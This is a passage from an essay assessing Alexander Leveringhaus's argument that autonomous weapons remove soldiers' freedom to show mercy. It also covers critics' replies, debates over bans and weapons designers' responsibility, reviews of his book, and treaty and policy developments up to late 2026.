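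Leveringhaus accepts much of this. He grants that an operator's chance of overriding a supervised weapon may be "vanishingly small", and that his argument then counts against many weapons already in use. Schwarz and Renic, critics of autonomous weapons, give the example of Project Maven, an American system that suggests targets. An officer still approves each target and is free to refuse, but may have to approve as many as 80 an hour, which leaves only 45 seconds to find a reason for refusing.

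### People are cruel as well as merciful

A soldier who is free to spare an enemy lawfully is also able to kill a prisoner unlawfully, and Arkin's hope that robots would behave better than soldiers depends on the fact that soldiers can misuse their freedom in this way. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, is immune to fear and anger, and reliably does what he means to do. According to Heller, decades of psychological research show that nobody is like this, especially in combat.

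Schwarz and Renic, replying to Heller, deny that the critics' argument depends on soldiers being good, or even mostly good. They object that a machine that doesn't understand what it means to kill someone takes over a role that has so far depended on human judgement. Even a soldier who fires at an area without knowing who is in it understands what it means to kill.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, responds that they never explain why this understanding would make war less violent. He takes them to be making a version of the compassion argument he finds in Leveringhaus, and gives the same answer to both. He thinks sparing people whom soldiers may lawfully kill is more likely to dehumanise war than to humanise it, because of the unintended consequences. One obvious consequence is that the man who survives may go on to kill someone,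 and for all Orwell knew, the runner he spared was carrying an order to attack.

Schwarz and Renic are right about the imaginary soldier, at least where Leveringhaus is concerned, because his argument does not depend on one. Orwell went to Spain to kill people, and the argument needs only that soldiers like him sometimes choose not to shoot. Human cruelty does not refute it either. An army that replaces its soldiers with machines loses both their cruelty and their mercy, and it can regret losing the mercy even if it is glad to lose the cruelty. But Heller also asks what moral objection would remain if machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. That question is harder for Leveringhaus, because the civilian lives saved may outweigh the mercy lost.

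### Could engineers program restraint?

Cantrell disputes step 4. He proposes that engineers program weapons to try non-lethal means first and to kill only when a rule obliges them to, for example to stop the enemy from capturing a member of their squad. Another rule would make a weapon hold its fire whenever an enemy soldier poses no direct threat to it or to nearby human soldiers. He admits that this would not be simple to program, but he thinks such machines could show more mercy than people have, since soldiers have seldom shown it on a large scale and propaganda encourages them to see the enemy as less than human.

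The second rule would probably have saved Orwell's man, who had both hands on his trousers. It would also have saved him every time, whereas another soldier in Orwell's place might well have fired. If mercy matters because of the lives it spares, a machine with this rule could do better than most soldiers. Leveringhaus would have to say that mercy matters for some other reason, perhaps because a person looks at this particular man and decides to let him live. The programmer's rule is humane, but it is just a stricter order, and a man it does not cover has nobody to appeal to. Still, Orwell's man would presumably have been just as grateful if the rule had spared him.

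Armies may not want such weapons. A machine that fired only at enemies who posed a direct threat could not ambush a supply column or bomb a barracks, so an army would lose much of the advantage it hoped to gain by building it.

It is also uncertain whether a machine must lack moral agency altogether. Misselhorn argues that some artificial systems can be moral agents in a basic sense, though not full ethical agents like human beings. A weapon with this basic agency might hold its fire on moral grounds that its makers had given it. But it might still be unable to do as Orwell did and set aside the purpose that had brought him to the trench.

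### The law permits killing but does not require it

The legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky extend the argument from morality to law. Like Leveringhaus, they assume that autonomous weapons could follow the rules at least as well as soldiers. They point out that the law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, so each side is free to use less force than the law allows. They fear that autonomous weapons would use all the permissible force against all legitimate targets, all the time. They quote a similar point from Heyns, who worried that these weapons would leave no room for moments when a soldier thinks an attack is lawful but awful.

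This adds a concern about scale that Orwell's story cannot convey. One soldier's pity saves one man, but many more people would die if the most force the law allows became the normal amount. The fear is somewhat exaggerated, because commanders would still choose how many machines to send and which kinds of targets to attack, and could use less force than the law allows. But the machines would not spare anyone within those target categories out of pity.

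Shany and Shereshevsky also give more weight than Leveringhaus to choice itself. He writes about pity and mercy, but they would value a soldier's refusal to shoot even if it came from a whim, because it means the outcome was not settled in advance and the person targeted can still hope. They regard this openness as part of human dignity, and so combine arguments about choice and dignity that Leveringhaus keeps separate. But it is odd to complain that autonomous weapons make war predetermined when another common complaint is that they are unpredictable. A soldier facing one can hope that it will break down or attack someone else, but not that it will take pity on him, and this lack of pity is closer to what Leveringhaus has in mind.

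Shany and Shereshevsky accept that other considerations could override their argument, particularly if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed soldiers and considerably reduced suffering. They add that the argument would weaken if engineers built weapons that imitated human restraint, as Cantrell proposes, although that restraint would still follow a script. They see few signs that states have concrete plans for such weapons.

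### How much is mercy worth?

Suppose in some campaign soldiers would kill 50 civilians by mistake and machines only 20, but the soldiers would also spare five enemies whom the machines would kill. If mercy matters only for the lives it saves, and all these lives count equally, using the machines is better because 25 fewer people would die. To resist this conclusion, Leveringhaus would have to hold that the freedom to refuse has some value of its own, and say roughly how much.

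In the handbook chapter, Leveringhaus concedes that saving lives could justify the loss of human agency. He says that the argument does not make it categorically wrong to replace soldiers with machines and "merely tries to raise the justificatory bar". Defenders of the weapons have to show that the humanitarian gains are high, but he does not say how high, so we cannot tell from the argument when they have succeeded.

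Leveringhaus sounded firmer in 2016 than in 2022, when he wrote only of "some loss". In the abstract of the companion article, he wrote that killer robots are morally bad because they replace human agency, and he called this "a development which should be resisted". In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he described the freedom not to pull the trigger as "essential for retaining our humanity" in war.

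The logic of the argument seems unchanged. Leveringhaus already accepted in the article that the enemy has no claim to mercy, so he could not weigh a right of the enemy's against the lives that machines might save. One can also resist a development without ruling it out in all circumstances. Shany and Shereshevsky cite the article as an application of threshold deontology, the view that a moral constraint holds until the consequences of respecting it become bad enough. To this extent, the 2022 chapter clarifies what he had meant.

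But something essential to our humanity should be very hard to outweigh, and Leveringhaus no longer describes the freedom to refuse that way. His main concern in 2022 is that unpredictable weapons will kill people by accident. So he now gives the argument less weight, though he still considers it sound. The later position is easier to defend, because Orwell's story gives us a reason to value mercy, but not to value it above the lives of civilians whom a more accurate machine would not have hit.

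## Did the book call for a ban, and how was its advice received?

Leveringhaus did not call for a general ban on autonomous weapons. According to Pakistan Today, he holds in the book that the argument from human agency, if it succeeds, counts strongly against building autonomous weapons to attack people directly, but that banning all autonomous weapons would be misplaced. A machine may be able to tell a missile from an aeroplane, a tank from another vehicle, or a submarine from another vessel, and one can imagine robots and drones that destroy only enemy robots and drones. He sees nothing illegal in these uses and no obvious reason to call them unethical.

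He also considers the wider ban that a pacifist might want, on any military use of machine autonomy, and objects that it is unclear how anyone could enforce it. States did ban blinding lasers before these were fully operational, as Bode and Huelss (2022) point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*. But a laser built to blind people is a recognisable device, whereas the difference between a supervised and an unsupervised drone may be a software setting. The same difficulty affects a narrower ban on weapons that target people, because the same drone might attack a lorry or a person, depending on its programming.

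By 2022 Leveringhaus was wary of moving from morality to law. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had said in 2019 that machines able to take lives without human involvement were morally repugnant and that international law should prohibit them. Leveringhaus replied that the law should not necessarily ban something because it is repugnant. He also distrusted the "yuck factor", since people are often disgusted by harmless things and untroubled by harmful ones. He left the legal question for another occasion, so his case against weapons that target people is a moral one, and it is uncertain whether he would support a treaty based on it.

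Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, rejects a universal ban more forcefully. He argues that a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law of war, and he offers an uncrewed fighter that attacks aircraft only inside a zone closed to civilian traffic. He adds that governments have a duty to defend their citizens, so anyone who asks Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a powerful weapon owes them a very good reason. Zając therefore places the burden of proof on supporters of a ban, whereas Leveringhaus, in the handbook chapter, places it on the weapons' defenders, who must show that the gains justify the loss of human agency.

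### People inside the tank

Nobody is inside a missile, but a tank usually has a crew of three or four and a submarine may have more than a hundred. A machine built to sink submarines may therefore count as aimed at people.

In 2022 Leveringhaus distinguished between deaths that a weapon's user intends and deaths that are a side effect, and he described machines that hunt tanks, submarines or radar stations as not deliberately programmed to attack human individuals. His example of Tom and the munitions factory seems to support this, since a machine could destroy a tank just as well if nobody were inside. But an army seldom needs to destroy an empty tank, because a tank is dangerous when people are operating it, and anti-tank weapons often stop it by killing or injuring them. By the standard he applies to machine guns in the book, the crew's deaths are therefore usually intended.

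Zając's fighter example suggests a better defence of the line. Everyone aboard a military aircraft in a closed combat zone is a combatant, and the crew can leave the fight only by bailing out, so he thinks a machine that shoots them down wrongs nobody. This defence works less well for tanks, because a tank crew can climb out with their hands up, and a machine programmed to recognise tanks may not detect the surrender. It also doesn't answer the argument from human agency, which is about people whom soldiers may kill without wronging them. For example, a captain who hears a crippled enemy submarine struggling to the surface can decide to let it go, while a machine that has matched the sound of its engines can't make that decision.

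The book's line therefore rests on two considerations that sometimes conflict, namely whether a machine can recognise the target and whether someone might have shown mercy to people inside it. Tanks and submarines are permitted targets because a machine can recognise them, but they have crews. Only targets with nobody inside, such as missiles and drones, are clearly outside the argument from human agency. Leveringhaus could still permit attacks on tanks, since he allows mercy to be outweighed and crews who fight at long range probably receive little of it, but he would then be accepting a small loss of mercy.

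### May engineers design these weapons?

In his conclusion, Leveringhaus asks whether robotics and AI researchers have a duty to keep their expertise from the military. According to *Pakistan Today*, he thinks they may take part in weapons research because some important political goals require weapons. But they should know the ethical and legal rules for weapons, consider the risks of what they are making, and reduce those risks through sound design. They should also work closely with the people who develop a "standard of care", presumably for how carefully armies must use the weapon.

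John Forge, a philosopher of science at the University of Sydney, holds that designing weapons is always wrong. According to the publisher's summary of his 2019 book, he argues that weapons research is the first step in producing weapons, that weapons are the means to harm, and that harming without justification is always wrong. He defended this position against Jai Galliott, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales, in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge 2021).

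Forge's central point is that a design outlives the situation that justified it. He accepts that the Soviet Union was justified in making T-34 tanks to fight the Germans. But anyone with the design can build more tanks, and the Soviet Union later used T-34s to put down the East German uprising in 1953 and the Hungarian revolution in 1956. The German army's standard rifle at the start of the Second World War dated from 1898, and the killing squads that murdered at least a million people in the Soviet Union used it too. Forge argues that because designers cannot foresee all such uses, they cannot have good reason to believe that a weapon will have only justified ones.

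Galliott objects that, by the same reasoning, car designers would be at fault, since cars also kill people. Forge convincingly replies that designers are responsible for an artefact's primary purpose, and that killing is the primary purpose of a weapon but not of a lorry, even if a terrorist drives one into a crowd. Galliott is more persuasive when he argues that less reputable manufacturers may take up the work if conscientious engineers withdraw. Perhaps nobody would then build the safeguards he has in mind, such as software that recognises a Red Cross symbol and aborts the strike. Forge replies that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, which many people would find hard to accept.

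Forge's own argument also has a gap. He holds that one may provide the means to harm if one has good reason to believe that this will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. A weapon could pass that test even if some of its uses were unjust, and the T-34 may well have passed it, given what a German victory would have meant. But Forge concludes that designers must abstain unless *all* the uses will be justified, which is a far stricter demand. He could reply that designers can't estimate the total harm over a century. That seems true and is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't show that every design will do more harm than good.

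Leveringhaus is closer to Forge than his conclusion suggests. He cites Forge's earlier book, *Designed to Kill*, for his 2022 definition of a weapon. In his 2021 foreword to the journal issue that carried the debate, he calls Forge's work on weapons research an inspiration. He also reviewed Forge's 2019 book that year. In his summary, its thesis is that inventing, developing and improving weapons is neither permissible nor excusable. He concludes that Forge has presented "a formidable challenge for practical ethics" and adds that it "remains to be seen" how to deal with it.

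That is a candid admission from someone who had defended weapons research five years earlier. His standard of care is not enough to meet the challenge, because a careful designer cannot control what a later government does with the design. Autonomous weapons make this problem worse in one respect, since software is easier to copy than a tank factory. But designers can also write limits into the software, such as disabling the weapon outside a given area or after a given date. These limits help only if later users cannot remove them.

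### What reviewers made of the book

Forge reviewed *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* in *Metascience* in June 2017. The publisher quotes him calling the book timely, "interesting and stimulating", and recommending it without hesitation. He also applauds anyone who writes about weapons research. Publishers choose quotes for their praise, so these are poor evidence of what he thought about the arguments, but they do show that he welcomed the book even though Leveringhaus permits what Forge condemns.

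Group Captain Mark Phelps, a barrister and legal adviser in the Royal Air Force, praises the book in *Air Power Review* as an important short guide to the main issues. He considers the question about human agency much harder than the others, because better technology might remove an objection about targeting errors but not an objection to machines killing people. His approval of the book's narrow scope carries some weight, because he was writing a thesis on cyber and autonomous warfare at the time and might have been expected to want cyber weapons included. However, his review is mostly summary. He mentions the campaign for a ban but not Leveringhaus's verdict on it, and he does not ask whether the argument from human agency succeeds.

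The reviewer for *Pakistan Today* disagrees with the book more openly. He or she praises its references and its overview of the ethical issues, but calls Leveringhaus "confused" in his discussion of a ban. The charge seems unfair, because the passage sets out what a pacifist could say and then gives a reason for doubting it. The reviewer also points out that Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban, and fears that autonomous weapons will make military action easier for some countries and so lead to more killing. That concern is reasonable, and a rule about targets does not address it. The reviewer is less reliable on chapter 3, claiming that Leveringhaus tries to prove that sometimes nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. In 2022 Leveringhaus cited that part of the book for the opposite view, that the people who deploy the weapon are answerable for the risk.

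### How scholars use it

Later writers have mostly discussed the argument from human agency, often as it appears in the companion article. Shany and Shereshevsky quote the article and make a legal argument on similar grounds, while Cantrell quotes the article to dispute it.

In international relations, Leveringhaus appears more as background. Bode and Huelss cite his 2016 work in their introduction, alongside two other authors, to illustrate concerns about right and wrong in warfare. They do not discuss his arguments there, and they take their definition of an autonomous weapon from Heyns. Galliott does not use Leveringhaus's definition either, but the American one. Neither Galliott nor Forge cites Leveringhaus in their debate, although they are arguing about the question in his conclusion and Leveringhaus wrote the foreword to the issue.

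The foreword may help to explain this modest reception. In it, Leveringhaus repeats his complaint that philosophers of war neglect military technology, and cites his book as one sign that this is changing.

### Three practical worries

By 2022 Leveringhaus thought the debate focused too much on machines programmed to kill people. He expected armies to prefer targets that machines can recognise more easily, and he raised three worries that apply even to weapons aimed at those targets. Two of these worries go back to the book, where, according to Phelps, Leveringhaus asks whether autonomy would make war more likely and whether it would undermine the peace afterwards.

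Leveringhaus's first worry is secrecy. A stealthy machine that needs no radio contact could slip into another country and destroy a research facility, and the public at home might never learn of it. Governments already use special forces and drones for small attacks that fall short of war, and he thinks autonomous weapons could encourage more of them. Bode and Huelss lend this some support by arguing that access to drones made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states, although no treaty had changed. Leveringhaus doubts, however, that anyone can show that a particular weapon causes more wars, just as nobody can tell whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have fought without nuclear weapons. He adds that more wars would not necessarily be worse, since the additional ones might be just.

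Leveringhaus also fears that nobody will be able to switch the weapons off. Landmines keep killing after a war ends, and an autonomous weapon could stay much readier for combat than a mine. He asks how an operator would regain control of an autonomous submarine on the high seas. A built-in timer could shut it down without radio contact, but would not help if the war ended in the second week of a three-month patrol. The UN convention under which states discuss autonomous weapons already requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set period.

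The third worry, recklessness, is the most serious because it applies to nearly every use. An autonomous tank might run over a civilian on the way to its target, or a submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. A robot that learns from experience might start treating children as threats after one child throws a rock. Leveringhaus suspects that precision weapons have already made armies careless, because commanders who trust the technology use it in crowded cities where accidents are bound to happen. He concludes that deploying autonomous weapons is "with few exceptions, morally reckless", and gives their use in extremely remote environments as a possible exception.

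This changes his practical advice considerably. In 2016 he used an autonomous tank-hunter as an example of a weapon that it would be wrong to ban, but in 2022 it was an example of one that most armies should not yet use. The two judgements are compatible, because one can oppose a ban on a weapon and still think it too dangerous for now. But a government that read only the book would get a more permissive view than its author later held. Even Zając, who opposes a ban, shares part of the concern. He wants armies to test each model in realistic conditions before they deploy it, and suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail.

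### Law and policy in late 2026

In a 2014 policy paper, two years before the book, Leveringhaus and Giacca urged governments to recognise the growing importance of robotic weapons and proposed steps towards regulation. More than a decade later, there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons.

States had a chance to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a review conference. Russia disrupted the opening by disputing the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, up from a little over 65 in September 2020 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A binding instrument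 need not be a ban, however, and many of these states may want one that permits some autonomous weapons.

The conference ended on 20 November without agreement to negotiate a new protocol. The Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the expert group will continue drafting rules until 2028 and is to recommend whether they should be legally binding.

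The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a treaty whose central distinction resembles the book's. Since 2021 it has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and regulate the rest. Armies could use the remaining weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only within limits on time, area and scale. They would also have to keep civilians out of danger and have people supervise the weapons and switch them off if necessary. In its statement to the conference, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC warned states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control", the contested requirement that people keep real control over a weapon's use of force.

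The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people fits the strong reasons Leveringhaus gave in 2016, and its limits on other weapons would address much of what worried him in 2022. The Red Cross goes further than he did by asking for binding law. Its proposal also faces the same difficulty about tanks, since it would protect a soldier on foot from autonomous attack but not the soldiers inside a vehicle. The resemblance is no evidence that the book influenced the proposal, because many participants in the debate could have drawn the distinction between people and equipment themselves.

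American policy is more permissive. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", and that senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles and other equipment are exempt from that review. While the Red Cross uses a distinction like Leveringhaus's to decide which weapons to forbid, the directive uses it to decide which need more scrutiny.

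While the experts continue drafting, armies will keep developing and using these weapons. Bode and Huelss argue that such practice can establish what states regard as an appropriate use of force before any treaty does. If they are right, some of the uses states are debating may already be normal by 2028.
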